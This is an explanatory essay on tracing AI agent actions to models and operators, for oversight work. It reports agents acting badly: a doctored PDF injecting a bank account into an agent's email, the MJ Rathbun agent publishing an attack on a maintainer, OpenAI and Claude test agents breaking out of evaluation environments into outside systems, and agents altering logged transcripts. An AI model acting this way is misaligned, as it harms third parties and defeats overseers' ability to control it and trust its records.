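Software engineers already use linked traces to follow requests across many programs inside a company. Each run gets one trace identifier. Each step gets its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines how one service passes these values to the next. An investigator could trace the sent email back through the clerk's approval and the model call to the sub-agent that read the attachment.

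The identifiers are plain numbers, so anyone who can edit the trace can give a step a false parent. A firm that expects disputes should record the steps in the same kind of tamper-evident log as its model calls. A trace also tends to cover only the company's own systems. The provider sees only the calls it receives, and the supplier sees only the email, so linking the three sets of records requires the provider's request identifier and the email's message identifier.

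A parent link records the order of events but not the cause. The agent may have read two documents that contained the same account number, or none of the documents it read may have mattered. Rerunning the model call can help identify the cause. Anthropic used resampling when it investigated its own models this year, restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript and changing the evidence it saw. An examiner could do the same with the bank message by running the call 50 times with the suspicious attachment and 50 times without it. If the bank paragraph appeared in 46 of the first set and none of the second, the attachment would be the likely cause. Zero appearances in 50 runs would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate without the attachment is below about 6%.

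### What is in use and what is only proposed

| Means | What it links to an action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, API keys and OAuth tokens | The account holder, and the agent if it has its own key | In general use |
| Linked traces | Calls, tools and approvals, mostly inside one company | Common in software, usually unsigned |
| Signed web requests | The holder of the key | Published standard |
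| Agent payment protocols | The agent, the user's authorisation or both | Published by Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe |
| Instance identifiers | One running copy of an agent | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation | A responsible person and the permissions granted | Research proposals that extend existing login standards |

NIST is still at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which places no duty on anyone. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*, the centre was interested in a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The notice for a November talk by one of the paper's authors, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing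 Standards for Agent Identity*, mentions more than 600 formal responses.

### The purchasing case with full records

Suppose all three companies had kept everything that the earlier sections recommend. The reconstruction might run as follows, with times in UTC.

1. **2 November 2026.** The head of purchasing signs a delegation that lets the agent confirm orders and delivery dates. It does not cover bank details.
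2. **6 November, 16:12.** A PDF that looks like a delivery notice reaches the firm's purchasing mailbox. The firm's software stores the file, its hash and the sender's address.
3. **9 November, 10:02:11.** The order software starts a run and gives it a trace identifier. The named model asks for the order and the email thread.
4. **10:02:20.** The agent software passes the PDF to a sub-agent that runs on a cheaper model, a default setting that nobody at the firm had noticed. The sub-agent's summary includes a new account number for the rebate. The provider's receipt names the cheaper model.
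5. **10:02:31.** The named model reads the summary and writes the 400-token message. A second receipt names this model and contains hashes of the input and output.
6. **10:04:05.** A clerk approves the message. The approval record includes what was on the clerk's screen, which was only the first three lines.
7. **10:04:06.** The mail software signs and sends the message. The supplier's server receives it three seconds later.
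8. **12 November.** The supplier pays €180,000 into the new account.
9. **20 November.** The supplier complains. The firm switches off the agent, copies its configuration and asks the provider to preserve the log and both model versions.
10. **24 to 30 November.** An examiner finds the same bank paragraph in all three companies' copies. An independent laboratory reruns both calls, and the results fit the models named on the receipts. Without the PDF, the paragraph never appears.

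Each party was partly right. The firm correctly suspected that a cheaper model played a part, but this was due to the firm's own software, not a swap by the provider. The provider was right about a doctored document. The supplier was right that a person at the firm was involved, although the clerk only approved the message and never saw the paragraph.

The records also identify the officer responsible for the agent and show that the message went beyond what that officer had authorised. They do not show who sent the PDF, which the police would have to investigate using the sender's address and the receiving bank account. The records are also not enough to determine who bears the loss, though a court would probably want to know why the approval screen hid most of the message.

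### The same case with only the received message

Now suppose that the firm and the provider kept nothing, and the supplier has only the original email on its server.

1. **9 November, 10:04:09.** The supplier's server receives the message and stores it with its headers.
2. **12 November.** The supplier pays.
3. **20 November.** The supplier complains and exports the original.
4. **Late November.** An examiner checks the mail signature. It is valid, so the firm's mail system sent the whole message, including the bank paragraph.
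5. **December.** An organisation with access to the provider's watermark detector tests the text and finds the mark.

In this version, the examiner can establish that the email came from the firm's system and has moderate support for the view that one of the provider's models wrote or reworked the text. Everything before 10:04 is missing, so the examiner cannot tell whether the paragraph came from a doctored attachment or from a thief who had the clerk's password and dictated it to the agent. The mark also does not help resolve the complaint about a cheaper model.

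The firm is still the author of the email, so the supplier knows whom to ask for an explanation.

### An anonymous operator and his agent

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, which is free software for building agents.

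In the third part of his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) used GitHub's public timestamps to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. He also asked anyone who claimed the agent was theirs to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. This is a sound test of who controls an account, and it works even if the person stays anonymous.

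The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and denied having ordered or read the post. The only logs to check this against were of the activity on GitHub. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had written the post while posing as an AI.

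The 59-hour run is good evidence against the last possibility, because a person has to sleep. It helps much less in distinguishing between the first two, because an agent that works around the clock produces the same timestamps whether or not its operator sent it a one-line instruction in the eighth hour. The lower odds for a directed attack are based mostly on other clues, such as the agent's apology and the absence of further attacks. The operator's statement also had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggested that they were written in different ways.

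The investigation therefore identified the account and the agent software, but not the model or the operator. Shambaugh thinks it matters little to victims whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. It would matter a good deal to a court deciding what the operator did wrong.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the opposite problem. 404 Media reported that a great deal of the seemingly impressive AI behaviour there was human activity. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54% of the activity, but adds that it is unclear whether this includes people who only prompted their agents. Agent identifiers would not show whether a human wrote a post, because a key stored in the agent's software signs whatever the agent posts, including a message its owner dictated word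 for word.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, reconstructing the timeline in hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first refused the material because it looked like an attack, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Its 16 July report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but the company did not know which model the system used, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

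On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, which at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Three matching details in separately kept records made a coincidence very unlikely.

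Hugging Face could not attribute the activity to specific models, but OpenAI then did so using its own transcripts. It identified two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and worked out what each had done. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings.

Two people from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI selected and supplied the data, and its own investigation was outside METR's remit. METR twice pointed out gaps or unclear points in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back and shared more.

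### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that Anthropic found only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and turned up all three incidents within a day. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude models had entered their systems.

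The search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant material, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Anthropic traced the four incidents to seven runs by four models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

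In both cases one company had developed the model, run it and kept the logs. That made it possible to identify the exact model, which is much harder when different companies do these things, as in the purchasing case. But good records did not help until someone had a reason to read them, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Five oversight tasks

| Task | What attribution can do today | Main gap |
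|---|---|---|
| Find the responsible party | Works well when an account or delegation leads to a known company | Anonymous accounts, as with MJ Rathbun |
| Reconstruct an incident | Works well if inputs, tool results and approvals survive | Incomplete searches, and logs that agents can alter |
| Identify affected versions | Works well for a developer with its own transcripts | Victims see the actions but not the model, as Hugging Face found |
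| Detect substitution | Works with attestation, reruns or repeated tests from outside | An action alone reveals almost nothing, and an agent may use several models by design |
| Reach agents on open-weight models that nobody marks | Works poorly | No provider's log, receipt or watermark need exist |

The third task has the clearest practical value. Because OpenAI knew which models were involved, it could shut down the work that used that family of research models. It reported having done this by 23 July, but it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. A purchasing firm could act in the same way after a warning from the developer if its logs recorded the dated version of the model. If the firm had logged only an alias, it would have to guess which past messages to check.

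An open-weight agent running on its operator's own computer is the hardest to trace. The operator can remove a watermarking step, leave out the receipts and delete the logs. A style test might suggest the model's family, but thousands of people may run the same weights. The remaining leads are whatever the agent used outside that computer, such as an email account, a rented server or a bank account.

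### Is attribution too late to matter?

A company that expects investigators to trace harm back to it has a reason to limit its agents' permissions and read its logs. Others can also learn what to look for from each traced incident, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's disclosure. There is better evidence that tracing informs others than that it deters operators. None of these cases shows an operator who held back for fear of being traced, and MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

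Critics can reply that attribution comes after the harm and misses the people who cause the most trouble. In the purchasing case, the supplier had paid eight days before anyone complained. A thief will not register an agent, and an operator who spreads the work over several providers can avoid leaving a full record with any of them. Rules about receipts and identifiers would then fall mainly on firms already willing to cooperate.

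That objection holds for records that only the operator keeps, but it is weaker if services require identification before letting an agent act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that counterparties could ask for more information as agents take on more complex roles. An open-weight agent can run without a provider, but it still needs someone else's system to publish code on GitHub or move money through a bank. Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable for their agents and require platforms to enforce identification.

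Such checks have two weaknesses. A service that accepts valid credentials will also accept stolen ones, and will then log the thief's actions under the victim's identity. An agent can also avoid rules for agents by posing as a human. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests puzzles like CAPTCHAs as a stopgap, but today's models can probably solve most puzzles that an ordinary customer can. A service could prevent this by identifying everyone, but that would seriously harm people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

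A service can avoid most of that burden by requiring proof of authority only for risky actions, such as adding a new payee, and leaving reading and ordinary messages open. The supplier could have refused to change any bank details without a signed delegation covering the change. The agent had no such delegation, so the €180,000 would not have been transferred. Calling the firm on the number the supplier already had would have worked just as well.
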